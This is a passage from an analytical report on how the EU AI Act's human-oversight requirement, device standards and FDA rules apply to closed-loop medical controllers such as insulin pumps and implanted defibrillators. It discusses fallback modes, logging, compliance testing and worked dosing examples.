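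The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, goes further in a non-binding guide to human oversight, generally recommending that a person validate each action of a high-risk system (AESIA, 2025). It advises against relying on oversight after the fact, because the harm may be hard to reverse, and calls for every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation. In one of its examples, a smart insulin pump proposes a dose, and the patient takes it only after a doctor has validated or adjusted it.

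AESIA's pump waits for a doctor's approval, so it is not a closed-loop device. But the agency requires that approval because a wrong dose could harm the patient, and the same reason applies to a closed loop. A controller that adjusts insulin every 5 to 10 minutes makes 144 to 288 decisions a day, so a doctor with 50 such patients would have to approve at least 7,200 adjustments daily, including at night.

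AESIA accepts that a person often cannot approve every action when there are many, and it warns readers not to treat its examples as specifications. It also advises more demanding checks and governance for systems with weaker human oversight. That advice would make little sense if the law set a minimum level of human intervention that no other safeguard could replace.

The same difficulty arises with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that irreversible actions require real-time intervention, such as a request for confirmation before the system acts. A defibrillator's shock is irreversible, but the person who could confirm it is unconscious. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 14(4) in much the same way and criticises it for naively assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that halting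 or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

If the strict reading is right, no manufacturer could lawfully sell the hypothetical defibrillator, however well it performed. A fixed-rule defibrillator that made more mistakes and had no better override could stay on sale because it is not AI. Patients would be worse off, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2's aim of minimising risks to health.

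A defender of the strict reading could argue that learned systems deserve harsher treatment because their errors are harder to foresee. Engineers can work out in advance how a fixed rule will respond to a given rhythm, but a network may fail on a signal that looks ordinary to them. This is a serious reason for caution, but the Act lists prohibited practices separately in Article 5, and it would be odd for lawmakers to ban a whole type of medical device through a design requirement.

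Under a less strict reading, any override would satisfy Article 14, even one that nobody can use in time. The manufacturer could then sell a useful device by adding an override button, but the requirement would not protect anyone.

### The design reading

Under the design reading, human oversight can consist entirely of preset limits, monitoring and later review when intervening during an episode would not help. Paragraph 3 supports this reading because it allows built-in measures to be sufficient. Paragraph 4 also supports it because "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five listed abilities, including the ability to stop the system.

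*Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which explains Article 14 but is not binding, states that such measures should ensure, "where appropriate", that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. A maximum number of shocks per episode would be one such constraint. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which leaves room for deciding not to intervene.

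The most relevant guidance for medical devices is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of answers on how the AI Act and device law fit together. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, both made up of national representatives, endorsed it, but it is not binding and does not represent the Commission's official position. Its answer to question 18 repeats the recital's point about constraints but omits "where appropriate", which makes it seem more absolute. The answer also states that manufacturers should allow human intervention in critical decisions.

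The answer to question 19 treats human oversight as risk control and applies the order of priority from device law. Manufacturers should first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then provide safety information. For surgical robots, the necessary level of oversight depends on the risk, and a health professional's opportunities to override the machine may vary. But the software of a highly autonomous robot should not allow people to intervene in critical parts of an operation if intervening would put the patient at risk.

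These two answers are compatible if intervention in critical decisions is the general rule, with an exception when it would endanger the patient. Stopping a surgical robot halfway through closing an artery, or cancelling a defibrillator's shock during fibrillation, could cause the harm that oversight is meant to prevent. The surgical example supports only part of the design reading, because a professional oversees the robot throughout the operation and can override it at other moments, while a patient with a defibrillator may go months without seeing anyone who understands the device.

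Baum, Kiener and colleagues make a fuller, philosophical case for oversight in advance in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner approved every message, she would lose the benefit of having a secretary. They propose that she instead set rules and limits beforehand, specify when the system must call on her, and later review its work and revise the rules. They argue that this is compatible with Article 14.

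The defibrillator fits this pattern quite well. The clinic programs it, the device runs for months, and the clinic reads the recordings and adjusts the settings. Baum and colleagues also identify four points at which such oversight can fail, and all four apply to the defibrillator. The clinic might choose an unsuitable setting (specification), the network might not apply the setting as the clinic understood it (translation), the device might exceed its limits (compliance), or nobody might read the recordings (inspection). Different people would be responsible in each case, which makes the scheme useful for investigating an accident.

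Baum and colleagues do not go as far as the design reading, because they want oversight in advance to complement real-time intervention, and they require the rules to include conditions for calling a person in. They also distinguish human oversight from design reviews and audits, because they think people carry out oversight while the system is in service. On this view, engineers' choices in the factory would not be enough, but the clinic's programming and reviews would count, especially if the implant also alerted staff to slower problems, such as repeated shocks or growing disagreement between the two detectors.

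### Does oversight by design empty the duty?

The obvious objection to the design reading is that it makes Article 14 redundant. Articles 9 and 15 already require providers to control risks and make their systems robust. If the same safety features also count as human oversight, a manufacturer can list a device's maximum number of shocks twice in the technical documentation and regard both duties as fulfilled. Paragraph 2 would also have no purpose, since it deals particularly with risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.

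The manufacturer would also be judging its own case, because it decides how autonomous the device will be and could then cite that autonomy as the reason nobody can intervene.

A built-in safety limit should count as human oversight only if it leaves someone with a decision to make and the information to make it. For example, a cap on shocks is a means of oversight as well as a safety feature if a clinician sets it for a particular patient, sees how it works in practice and can change it. If nobody can change the cap, it is only a safety feature. This reading fits recital 73, which pairs built-in constraints with responsiveness to a human operator.

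Under this narrower design reading, Article 14 would still add to the manufacturer's duties. The defibrillator would need recordings of untreated episodes, a display that clinicians can interpret, alerts for slower problems and a way to disable the network. The manufacturer would also have to show, with figures for how quickly harm occurs, that an override during an episode would not help. A company selling an insulin controller could not use that argument to leave out a stop function, because its users often have time to use one.

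This narrower version is the most convincing interpretation of Article 14 because it gives effect to both "effectively overseen" and "as appropriate and proportionate" without requiring an override that would make patients less safe. Clinic visits also take place "during the period in which they are in use", since that period includes the months between shocks. A court might still find that reviews every few months are too infrequent to be effective, especially if the device could transmit its recordings every night.

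The choice of reading also affects who takes the blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a warning by the legal scholar Fink that human overseers may become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A token override would increase this danger, because the manufacturer could blame the patient for not pressing the button. Baum and colleagues instead hold people morally answerable if they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even when they were not at fault. That is fairer to the patient, but it could be hard on a clinician who had only a few manufacturer-supplied settings to choose from.

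### The missing overseer

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system according to the instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, a law firm's article, describes the deployer as usually a hospital or other healthcare facility.

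At home there may be no deployer, because the Act's definition excludes purely personal use. Article 2(10) also exempts people who use a system for that purpose from a deployer's obligations. A patient with an insulin pump is a user under the MDR, whose definition covers lay people as well as health professionals. But MDCG 2025-6 warns that "deployer" cannot be understood as referring to "user". If the patient is the only person using the pump, Article 26 does not require anyone to monitor it.

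Giving patients a deployer's duties would make little sense as a solution. Few could be expected to keep six months of logs or notify a market surveillance authority, and falling asleep should not put them in breach of EU law. The exemption is reasonable, but the Act does not transfer the task to anyone else.

This gap also affects Article 14. The five abilities in paragraph 4 are for people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and without a deployer nobody has assigned it. There is also nobody to carry out the measures that paragraph 3 allows a provider to leave to the deployer. The manufacturer must still meet the general duty in paragraph 1, but can do so only through built-in measures. For home devices, the Act's definitions therefore favour some form of the design reading.

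Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act*, criticises the same gap from the patient's side. The Act requires providers to inform professional users but establishes no duties towards patients. Ebers finds only two individual rights, to complain to a market surveillance authority and to have certain decisions explained. Article 86 limits the right to an explanation to decisions that a deployer makes with the help of a system listed in Annex III. Under the AI Act, a patient whose implant shocked them by mistake would normally have only the right to complain.

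The MDR fills part of the gap by requiring manufacturers to take account of the intended user's knowledge and reduce the risk of errors in use. An insulin pump for home use therefore needs instructions and alarms that a lay person can follow. These duties can help the patient oversee the device better, but they do not ensure that anyone is watching when the patient is asleep or is a small child.

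One way to close the gap would be to treat the clinic as the deployer. This argument is stronger for the defibrillator than for the insulin pump. The patient cannot operate the defibrillator, while the clinic implants it, programs it and receives its recordings, so it is natural to regard the clinic as using the device under its own authority. The patient operates an insulin pump day to day, so a clinic that only reviews the data and adjusts the settings is less clearly using the pump under its own authority.

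A clinic that did become the deployer would have to suspend the system under Article 26(5) if it had reason to think that using it according to the instructions might present a risk. Suspending a whole defibrillator would leave the patient without protection. If the implant has a second detector that uses fixed rules, the clinic can suspend the network alone and let that detector take over. The manufacturer therefore has to provide this fallback mode before any clinic needs it.

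Article 19 requires the manufacturer of a home device to keep logs under its control for at least six months, and the manufacturer must also monitor how its products perform after sale. These duties are mainly about product safety. They do not clearly require the company to notice that one patient's detector has begun to misread the signal, or to phone that patient's doctor, even when it runs the server that stores the recordings and might seem best placed to keep watch. Whether anyone else must do these things depends largely on national rules for medical practice, because Ebers finds no harmonised EU duties for health professionals who use devices.

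### How to test compliance

A notified body will have to judge whether the manufacturer's oversight measures are good enough. MDCG 2025-6 lists human oversight among the things manufacturers must validate under the AI Act, but it does not describe a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible methods ranging from a simple checklist to a full experiment.

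A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether its overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. It would be cheap and easy to apply, but a defibrillator could pass because it has a stop button, even though an unconscious patient couldn't press it. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers measured how many errors the overseers noticed and whether they intervened correctly. Langer and colleagues expect experiments to give much better evidence, but at a high cost, and results from one setting may not hold in another.

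They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did the best it could. The European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 do not provide such standards, because they deal with classification.

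A sensible test of the hypothetical defibrillator would cover what people can actually do. Engineers could check on a test bench that a stop command disables the network and that the older detector takes over without a gap. At the moment of the switch, they could feed in signals recorded during fibrillation, when a delay would be most dangerous. Clinic staff could then review a set of recordings and decide which patients need new settings.

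AESIA's guide suggests a useful method for the second part, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice them. The agency would allow this only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could cause harm. For the defibrillator, the test set could include harmless rhythms that the device had labelled as fibrillation and episodes of fibrillation that it had dismissed.

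Waiting for real errors would take too long. Leong and colleagues report that 1.73% of patients whose device has a wire through a vein receive inappropriate shocks each year, so a clinic with 500 such patients would see about nine cases annually. If the notified body wanted 95% confidence that staff recognise at least 95% of these errors, they would have to recognise 59 in a row, because someone with a true success rate of 95% would manage this only about once in 20 attempts (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The clinic would need almost seven years to collect that many cases, but its staff could read 59 prepared recordings in a few days.

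A good result would still apply only to the conditions of the test. Staff who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they do at the end of a busy afternoon, and a manufacturer can't control how many recordings a hospital gives each person. The researchers could make the test more realistic by mixing the errors into a normal workload. For an insulin pump, they would need to recruit patients and parents and test some of them at night.

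Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. Medical device companies already have some of the necessary experience, because the MDR requires them to consider how the intended users will handle a device. It is unclear how often they would have to repeat the work. A manufacturer could reasonably repeat the bench test every time it retrains the network, but repeat the test with clinic staff only if the new version makes different kinds of error or presents its recordings differently.

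## Safety standards and US rules for closed-loop controllers

Safety rules for closed-loop controllers existed long before the AI Act. Under these rules, manufacturers limit in advance what the controller can deliver, build the device to detect its own faults, and decide how it will respond to them. They rely on a person's attention only after these measures, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects them to show by testing that people can respond in time. Most of the rules apply to both fixed-rule and learned controllers, so a manufacturer doesn't first have to determine whether its product is AI.

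### Why warnings come last

For human oversight, MDCG 2025-6 uses the same order of priority as ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Safe design comes first, then protective measures, then safety information such as warnings and training.

Several measures can reduce the risk that an insulin pump delivers far too much insulin at night. A motor that cannot exceed a certain rate is safe design. An alarm and software that stops the pump when glucose falls are both protective measures. A line in the manual advising users to check their glucose before bed is information. The motor limit works while everyone is asleep, but the advice works only if the user reads, remembers and follows it.

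Alarms are hard to place in this order. The MDR lists them as protective measures, alongside safeguards that work by themselves, but an alarm protects the patient only if someone responds. The 17-year-old whom Buckingham and colleagues describe slept through hers for more than two hours. A manufacturer that replaces an automatic shut-off with an alarm is still using a protective measure, but the patient loses most of the protection at night.

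Following ISO 14971 also has a legal benefit in the EU. The European Commission's *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024) lists the European version of ISO 14971 among the harmonised standards for the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

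### The loop in IEC 60601-1-10

IEC 60601-1-10 is the main international standard for closed-loop controllers in medical electrical equipment. The first edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), covers the analysis, design and testing of many types of controller, including adaptive controllers, fuzzy logic and neural networks. It applies only to physiologic loops.

The standard describes the loop as a chain of variables. Suppose the user of an insulin system sets a target of 110 mg/dl, the command variable. The device turns it into a reference value *w* and compares it with the feedback *f*, which is the sensor reading. The error is

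$$e = w - f$$

When the glucose reading is 180 mg/dl, the error is 110 − 180 = −70 mg/dl, and the controller raises the insulin rate. The controller output *x* is the commanded dose, the manipulated variable *m* is the dose the pump delivers, and the physiologic variable *y* is the patient's actual glucose. A meal that the user forgot to announce is a disturbance.

Separating these variables helps engineers find failures. If the pump's tube is blocked, *x* and *m* differ because the controller signals for insulin that the patient never receives. The feedback *f* is only an estimate of *y*. FDA's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, gives the example of newborns on automated oxygen. The device is meant to control arterial oxygen saturation, but continuous blood tests may be impossible, so the controller relies on a sensor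 that estimates saturation from outside the body. A nurse who watches only the screen sees the same estimate and may make the same mistake as the controller.

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the final draft of the second amendment, clarifies what counts as a physiologic closed loop. A machine that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls counts only if it also restarts the infusion when the level recovers, because stopping alone does not control the oxygen level. This matters for oversight because a person has to decide whether restarting is safe if the machine only stops the infusion.

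Manufacturers must also work out how patients respond to the treatment and how that response varies between people and within one person over time. Where practicable, they build and justify a mathematical model of the patient, including its uncertainty. This work is a large part of what replaces approval of each dose, because the controller will treat patients its designers have never met.

The standard defines the part of the controller that calculates the output as having a "deterministic relationship" to the feedback. A neural network can fit this definition if the manufacturer freezes it before sale. A network that keeps learning from its user is harder to check, because tests done before sale apply only to the version tested.

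The IEC 60601 series does not cover the implanted parts of pacemakers, defibrillators and brain stimulators, which have their own family of standards. IEC 60601-1-10 is therefore a source of good practice for the devices with the shortest time to harm, but it does not apply to them. FDA considers parts of its closed-loop guidance relevant to these implants but warns that they may need additional safeguards, for example because they stay in use for so long.

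CENELEC published the European version of the second amendment, *Medical electrical equipment* (2021), a year later. A working group has since drafted a second edition that will replace the 2007 text. ISO's catalogue lists it as IEC's *Medical electrical equipment*.

### Limits, fallback modes and what the operator sees

FDA suggests that manufacturers set upper and lower limits on a controller's output, limit how quickly the output may change, and limit the total delivered over time, including any amount to which the body has not yet responded. For instance, a controller that mixes anaesthetic gases should never supply less than 21% oxygen, roughly the level in air.

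The limit on the total is particularly important for insulin. A controller limited to 3 units an hour could deliver 12 units in four hours, and much of that insulin would still be active at the end. A second limit of 5 units of active insulin would stop the build-up after 1 hour and 40 minutes if none had worn off.

Some patients will need more than a tight limit allows, so FDA recommends that the device alert the user when it has been delivering the maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. This is a good use of the user's attention because the user can often find out what is wrong, while the controller cannot fix a leaking tube or recognise an infection.

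If the device detects a fault and stops its closed loop, it enters a fallback mode. FDA recommends that this mode never make it harder for the user to take over treatment safely. If the fallback mode depends on the user, the manufacturer should consider how long the user needs to react, whether they can reach the controls and how much training they need. In doing so, the manufacturer applies the terms of the time-to-harm inequality before anyone is hurt.

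The amended usability clause of IEC 60601-1-10 covers the current values of the target, the controller's output and the measurement being controlled. It also covers any other patient measurement the controller uses, such as a newborn's pulse rate when that helps determine the oxygen setting. The device must be able to log all these values in enough detail, and for long enough, to suit the hazards involved.

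Current values alone can mislead staff, because a closed-loop controller can mask a patient's decline. For example, if a patient receiving a drug that raises blood pressure is bleeding internally, the controller gives more of the drug as the pressure falls, and the pressure returns to normal. The low-pressure alarm stays silent, and because nurses don't have to adjust the dose by hand, they may not notice that the patient needs more of the drug. FDA recommends showing the current and past amounts delivered, with alarms if necessary, so that staff can notice a dose that keeps rising.

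### Degrees of autonomy

IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report, offers a way to describe how much a medical device does by itself. It divides a task into four functions, which are generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result, and describes each by how much the machine does and how much is left to a person. Like other technical reports, it provides guidance and sets no requirements.

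In an advisory system for blood-pressure drugs, the software generates a dose, and the clinician selects and executes it. A hybrid insulin system performs all four functions overnight (monitoring, generating, selecting and executing), and a user who is awake shares only the monitoring. Describing oversight by function is more useful than the label "human on the loop" because it identifies which tasks the human still performs.

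A highly autonomous device is not necessarily a high-risk one. Pacemakers that withhold unnecessary pulses are highly autonomous and have protected patients for decades. A simple infusion pump can kill a patient if the nurse who sets the rate types an extra zero. Whatever the device's degree of autonomy, its manufacturer has to assess its potential harm under ISO 14971.

### Evidence that people can step in

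FDA warns of automation bias and three other ways automation can make people worse at supervising it. Users can become complacent and check the device less often, lose track of the patient's condition, and over time forget how to make the decisions that the device now makes for them. A nurse who has not adjusted an infusion by hand for two years may have to do so when the controller fails.

The agency's most important recommendation for oversight applies when the instructions tell the user to recognise an emerging danger and intervene. The manufacturer should then provide results from human factors testing, in which representative users operate the device, to show that relying on the user adequately controls the risk. If a fallback mode needs a response from the user, the manufacturer should also verify that users can carry it out.

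This test is more demanding than checking for a stop button. The maker of an implanted defibrillator could not pass it by telling patients to cancel a mistaken shock. The maker of an insulin system might pass it for users who are awake, but would need separate evidence for sleeping users.

FDA accepts simulations for much of this testing but warns that they may miss errors that arise only in real use. A test participant in a laboratory expects something to go wrong, unlike a parent whose child's pump has worked for eight months. The agency therefore recommends recording how users respond to faults and fallback modes during clinical studies. It also suggests that training include failed alarms and periods of complacency, so that users experience them before they occur in real use.

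Engineers can test a controller in far more situations on a computer than on patients. They may simulate the whole system, or connect the real pump and controller to a simulated patient. FDA expects that the patient model used for testing will generally differ from the one used to design the controller. If the two were the same, a mistaken assumption about how quickly insulin works could pass unnoticed from the design into the test.

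The guidance is not binding and does not offer specific recommendations on machine learning. For a learned controller, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, the training process and the data, and to explain how the patients in the data represent the intended users. FDA also recommends that manufacturers discuss the test plan with the agency before applying. A manufacturer of a learned controller therefore has more to negotiate with FDA case by case than one whose controller follows equations.

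### The US rule for insulin controllers

FDA has binding requirements for insulin controllers designed to work with separately approved sensors and pumps. It classified the first such controller, Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ, in December 2019, and its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the requirements to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356.

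The rule puts these controllers in class II, the middle of the three US classes, whereas the EU puts closed-loop insulin systems in class III. Manufacturers of later controllers can use the 510(k) process by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Every controller must also meet a list of special controls.

The manufacturer of a closed-loop controller needs clinical data from the intended users in realistic situations, and a human factors study showing that they can use the device safely. If the controller works with several types of insulin, the manufacturer must test each one or justify not doing so. The manufacturer must also trace every hazard to a risk control and show that the control works in the final design. The label must advise against use in children unless there is evidence that the device is safe for them. FDA can also require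 data collection after sale to look for rare harms.

Treatment must remain safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns. The controller must also operate safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds. FDA's table of risks lists engineering measures for lost communication, but not training or warnings.

**Logging.** The controller must store the commands it issues, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, connections made and lost, and alarms with users' acknowledgements. After a seizure, an investigator could see that an alarm sounded at 2:10, that nobody acknowledged it until 3:40, and what the controller told the pump to do in between. The log required by IEC 60601-1-10 adds the glucose readings and targets behind those commands. Investigators need both logs to tell whether the controller made a bad decision or someone missed an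 alarm.

Manufacturers need a training plan for users and healthcare providers, which may cover when not to use the device. The label must report how the device performed when intended users operated it, including episodes of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids that too little insulin can cause. Nobody has to be able to explain why the controller chose a particular dose.

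The rule does not mention an override or a stop button. It requires the controller to log alarms but does not specify which alarms the system must have. A controller with no alarms would probably fail the human factors study, and the pump and sensor must meet their own rules. Still, FDA can accept a range of arrangements, and many of the requirements depend on what the agency considers appropriate. This suits a fast-changing technology but makes it harder for patients or clinicians to know in advance how much control they will have.

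FDA still applies the rule to new products. On 3 December 2025, it cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which runs on the pump (FDA, 2025). Users can turn the algorithm off and switch to a manual mode. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), dated 3 February, covers a Medtronic algorithm for predicted low glucose that has no user interface. All of its alerts and settings go through a compatible pump or a phone app.

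Such modular products divide oversight between components and sometimes between companies. The rule therefore requires the manufacturer to agree with the makers of connected devices on who handles complaints, investigations and reports of harm. Under Article 14, the provider of a learned controller without a screen would have to make effective oversight possible through an interface that another company might design and update.

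### When the sensor signal drops out

Suppose an insulin controller is infusing 3 units an hour at 2 a.m. because its user's glucose is high after a late dinner. The user's preprogrammed rate is 1 unit an hour. The user then rolls onto the sensor, and the signal stops.

The device first has to detect that a reading is missing or false. A missing reading is easy to detect because readings should arrive every few minutes. The software can also reject a false reading if the change is implausibly fast, such as a drop from 140 mg/dl to 60 mg/dl in five minutes, which is 16 mg/dl a minute. Gradual errors are harder to detect. If the sensor drifts downwards by 20 mg/dl over a day, no single reading will look wrong. FDA lists drift, noise and missing data among the problems that manufacturers must consider, and notes that some devices may need to monitor the sensor's performance or switch to a backup.

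The controller should tolerate a short gap, since entering the fallback mode after every missed reading would disrupt treatment and annoy the user. An FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics gives the Omnipod 5's limit as 20 minutes without data. If the controller in this example kept infusing 3 units an hour for that long, it would deliver 1 unit instead of the usual third of a unit. For a user whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dl per unit, the extra two-thirds would eventually lower it by about 33 mg/dl. If the controller held the same rate until 8 a.m., it would deliver 12 units too many, which would theoretically lower glucose by 600 mg/dl and could kill the user without treatment.

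The device therefore has to limit delivery even before it has identified the fault. One option is to stop the insulin, which prevents a further overdose but leads to high glucose and eventually ketoacidosis if the user stays asleep. The Omnipod 5 instead switches to a limited mode that gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin. FDA describes a similar fallback for drug delivery in general, in which treatment continues at a predetermined level while the device alerts the user.

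A preprogrammed rate is a sensible compromise, but only if it is right for the patient. A clinic may have set the rate two years ago, and the controller may have compensated every night since then for a change in the patient's needs. Nobody would then have had a reason to correct the setting until the sensor failed. Clinics can reduce this risk by reviewing the fallback settings along with the glucose records.

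The alert is the first step that needs a person. The alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, sets an alarm's priority by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could occur. In its most urgent category, harm can develop faster than a person can usually correct the problem, so an alarm cannot be the main protection. A lost glucose signal is much less urgent if the device has a safe fallback mode. In a hospital system that doses blood-pressure drugs, a lost sensor signal could cause harm within minutes and would need a high-priority alarm.

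These rules also apply to alerts that a manufacturer calls phone notifications. FDA counts any alert intended to control a risk as an alarm condition, so the manufacturer should evaluate it as part of the alarm system. The message should explain why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem. The first line should probably say what to do, because someone who wakes at 2 a.m. may take in only that line.

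Resuming automatic control can also be risky. The Omnipod 5 resumes full automation when a valid reading returns, which is convenient if the user never woke. But if the user woke, saw that the pump had changed mode and injected 3 units with an insulin pen, the controller would not know about the injection and could treat the same high glucose again. FDA recommends asking the user about any manual treatment before automatic control resumes. That would leave a sleeping user in the fallback mode until morning, so the manufacturer has to weigh the risk of a longer fallback against the risk of giving too much insulin.

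All of this works only if the fallback mode stays safe for as long as the slowest user takes to respond, which may be eight hours for an insulin system worn at night. A fallback mode that stops a pacemaker's pulses would not be safe for even ten seconds in a patient whose heart depends on them.

### Updating a learned controller

A manufacturer may want to retrain a learned controller as it collects more data, but each new version could behave differently from the one the regulator reviewed. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

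FDA finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, evaluating the result and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

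For example, the maker of a learned insulin controller might plan to retrain it twice a year. The protocol could require testing each new version on data from patients not included in the training, and forbid the release of any version that caused more low glucose, overall or in children. If a version failed, users would keep the old one. Changes such as offering the controller to pregnant women or doubling its maximum dose would fall outside the plan and need a new authorisation.

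The plan gives people real control over a device that acts without them, but they exercise that control months before any dose. FDA reviews the limits on changes and the tests for them, not each new version. A weak test would therefore let through repeated bad updates, which could reach every user of the device.

Updates can also make what users have learned about a device out of date. A father may know from experience that his daughter's pump cuts the insulin when her glucose falls to about 90 mg/dL. If a new version waits until 80 because its forecasts are more accurate, he may think it has failed and give her sugar she does not need. The controller may be better by every measure in the protocol and still be harder for him to supervise. A good plan would state which changes require the manufacturer to inform users or repeat the human factors study.

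European manufacturers could reuse some of this work to show that they had planned an update, so that it does not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. But for a class III device, the notified body must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance, so a plan that satisfies FDA does not by itself permit the same update in Europe.

### The European standard for human oversight

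The AI Act leaves most technical details to harmonised standards. Värri, writing in a Finnish journal, explains that a provider who fully implements them is presumed to conform to the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still unfinished in December 2025.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the main AI standards. According to the law firm CMS (2025), the measures reduce the number of stages before publication and assign the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

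Their concern is relevant to medical devices because a standard that covers recruitment software and border control as well as implants needs comments from people who know how implants fail, and a faster process may give them fewer opportunities to comment. But delay also has drawbacks. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action*, based partly on 20 consultations with people in the public sector, companies, universities and civil society, found in May 2026 that the standards were still incomplete and that notified bodies lacked capacity.

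Existing device standards will not fill the gap completely. The European Commission lists EN 60601-1, the parent standard for medical electrical equipment, as harmonised under the MDR, with a date of 17 June 2026. But following a standard harmonised under the MDR does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO 14971 deals with harm to people's health, property and the environment, but not with fundamental rights, which Article 14 also covers.

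The overlap is still large. A manufacturer that follows IEC 60601-1-10 already logs what the controller measured and did, and has analysed its fallback modes. It could give the logs and analysis to the notified body as part of its case under Article 14. If prEN 18229-1 recognised such evidence, manufacturers would not have to repeat the work.

The greater risk is that a general standard will require a live override for every system. A defibrillator manufacturer could not usefully implement this, so it would lose the presumption of conformity. Because harmonised standards are voluntary, it could still try to prove compliance directly, but it would have to persuade a notified body to accept a different approach.

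FDA's approach to human factors testing suggests a better rule. If a manufacturer relies on a person to prevent harm, it should have to prove that the person can do so in time. Otherwise, it should have to prove that the device's limits and fallback modes work without human help.

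## Insulin delivery: the patient as supervisor

In automated insulin delivery, the patient oversees the controller, or a parent does if the patient is a child. Trials show that these systems keep glucose in a healthy range for longer than patients manage without them, especially at night. It is less clear how much this supervision adds.

Most of the systems in the large trials use controllers that may not count as AI under the AI Act. The trials of learned controllers are smaller and more recent.

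### One dosing cycle

Suppose a woman with a hybrid system is sitting at home at 9 p.m., two hours after dinner. Her pump normally infuses 1 unit of insulin an hour, each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dl, and her controller's target is 110 mg/dl. Her sensor reads 200 mg/dl.

The controller first forecasts where her glucose is heading. It estimates that the rest of her dinner will add 30 mg/dl. It also keeps a running total of active insulin, meaning insulin that the pump has delivered beyond her background needs and that has yet to take effect. She has 1 unit left from her dinner dose, so the forecast is

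$$200 + 30 - (1 \times 50) = 180 \text{ mg/dl}$$

That is 70 mg/dl above the target, so she needs another 70 ÷ 50 = 1.4 units. If the controller ignored the active unit, it would calculate 2.4 units, and her glucose would eventually fall to about 60 mg/dl.

A cap of 3 units an hour prevents the controller in this example from delivering the 1.4 units at once. It can deliver 0.25 units in the next five minutes, compared with the usual 0.08. When a new reading arrives, the controller repeats the calculation and gives less if her glucose has started to fall.

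The cap also limits the damage from a false reading. If her glucose was really 120 mg/dl, the extra 0.17 units would lower it by only about 8 mg/dl. But over an hour of false readings, the pump would deliver 2 extra units, enough to lower her glucose by 100 mg/dl and put her in danger. A cap can turn a sudden overdose into a gradual one, which gives her time to notice the problem.

Commercial systems differ in the details. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, Tandem's Control-IQ aims for a glucose level of 112.5 to 120 mg/dl in sleep mode and 140 to 160 mg/dl in exercise mode, and in exercise mode it suspends background insulin if it predicts a level below 80. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* explains that the iLet, made by Beta Bionics, recalculates active insulin every 5 minutes, assuming that insulin peaks in the blood 65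 minutes after delivery.

### Why nobody can take back a dose

*Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* puts the delay in absorbing insulin from under the skin at 30 to 100 minutes. A simple model shows what this means for someone who discovers an overdose. If insulin enters the blood and leaves it at the same rate, and its level in the blood peaks after 65 minutes, the share of a dose still in the body after *t* minutes is

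$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{65}\right)e^{-t/65}$$

About 74% of the dose remains after 65 minutes, 41% after 130 minutes and 20% after 195 minutes. If a user notices the mistake an hour later, most of the insulin has yet to act, and the pump cannot remove it.

The pump can only withhold the next doses, which may not be enough after a large mistake at a meal. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* cites a study in which 82% of adults with diabetes overestimated the carbohydrates in foods they often ate, by 40% on average. If the woman in the example enters 84 grams for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams, she receives 2.4 units too many. The controller needs almost two and a half hours to make up the difference by withholding her background insulin of 1 unit an hour, while she can do so in a minute by eating another 24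 grams of carbohydrate.

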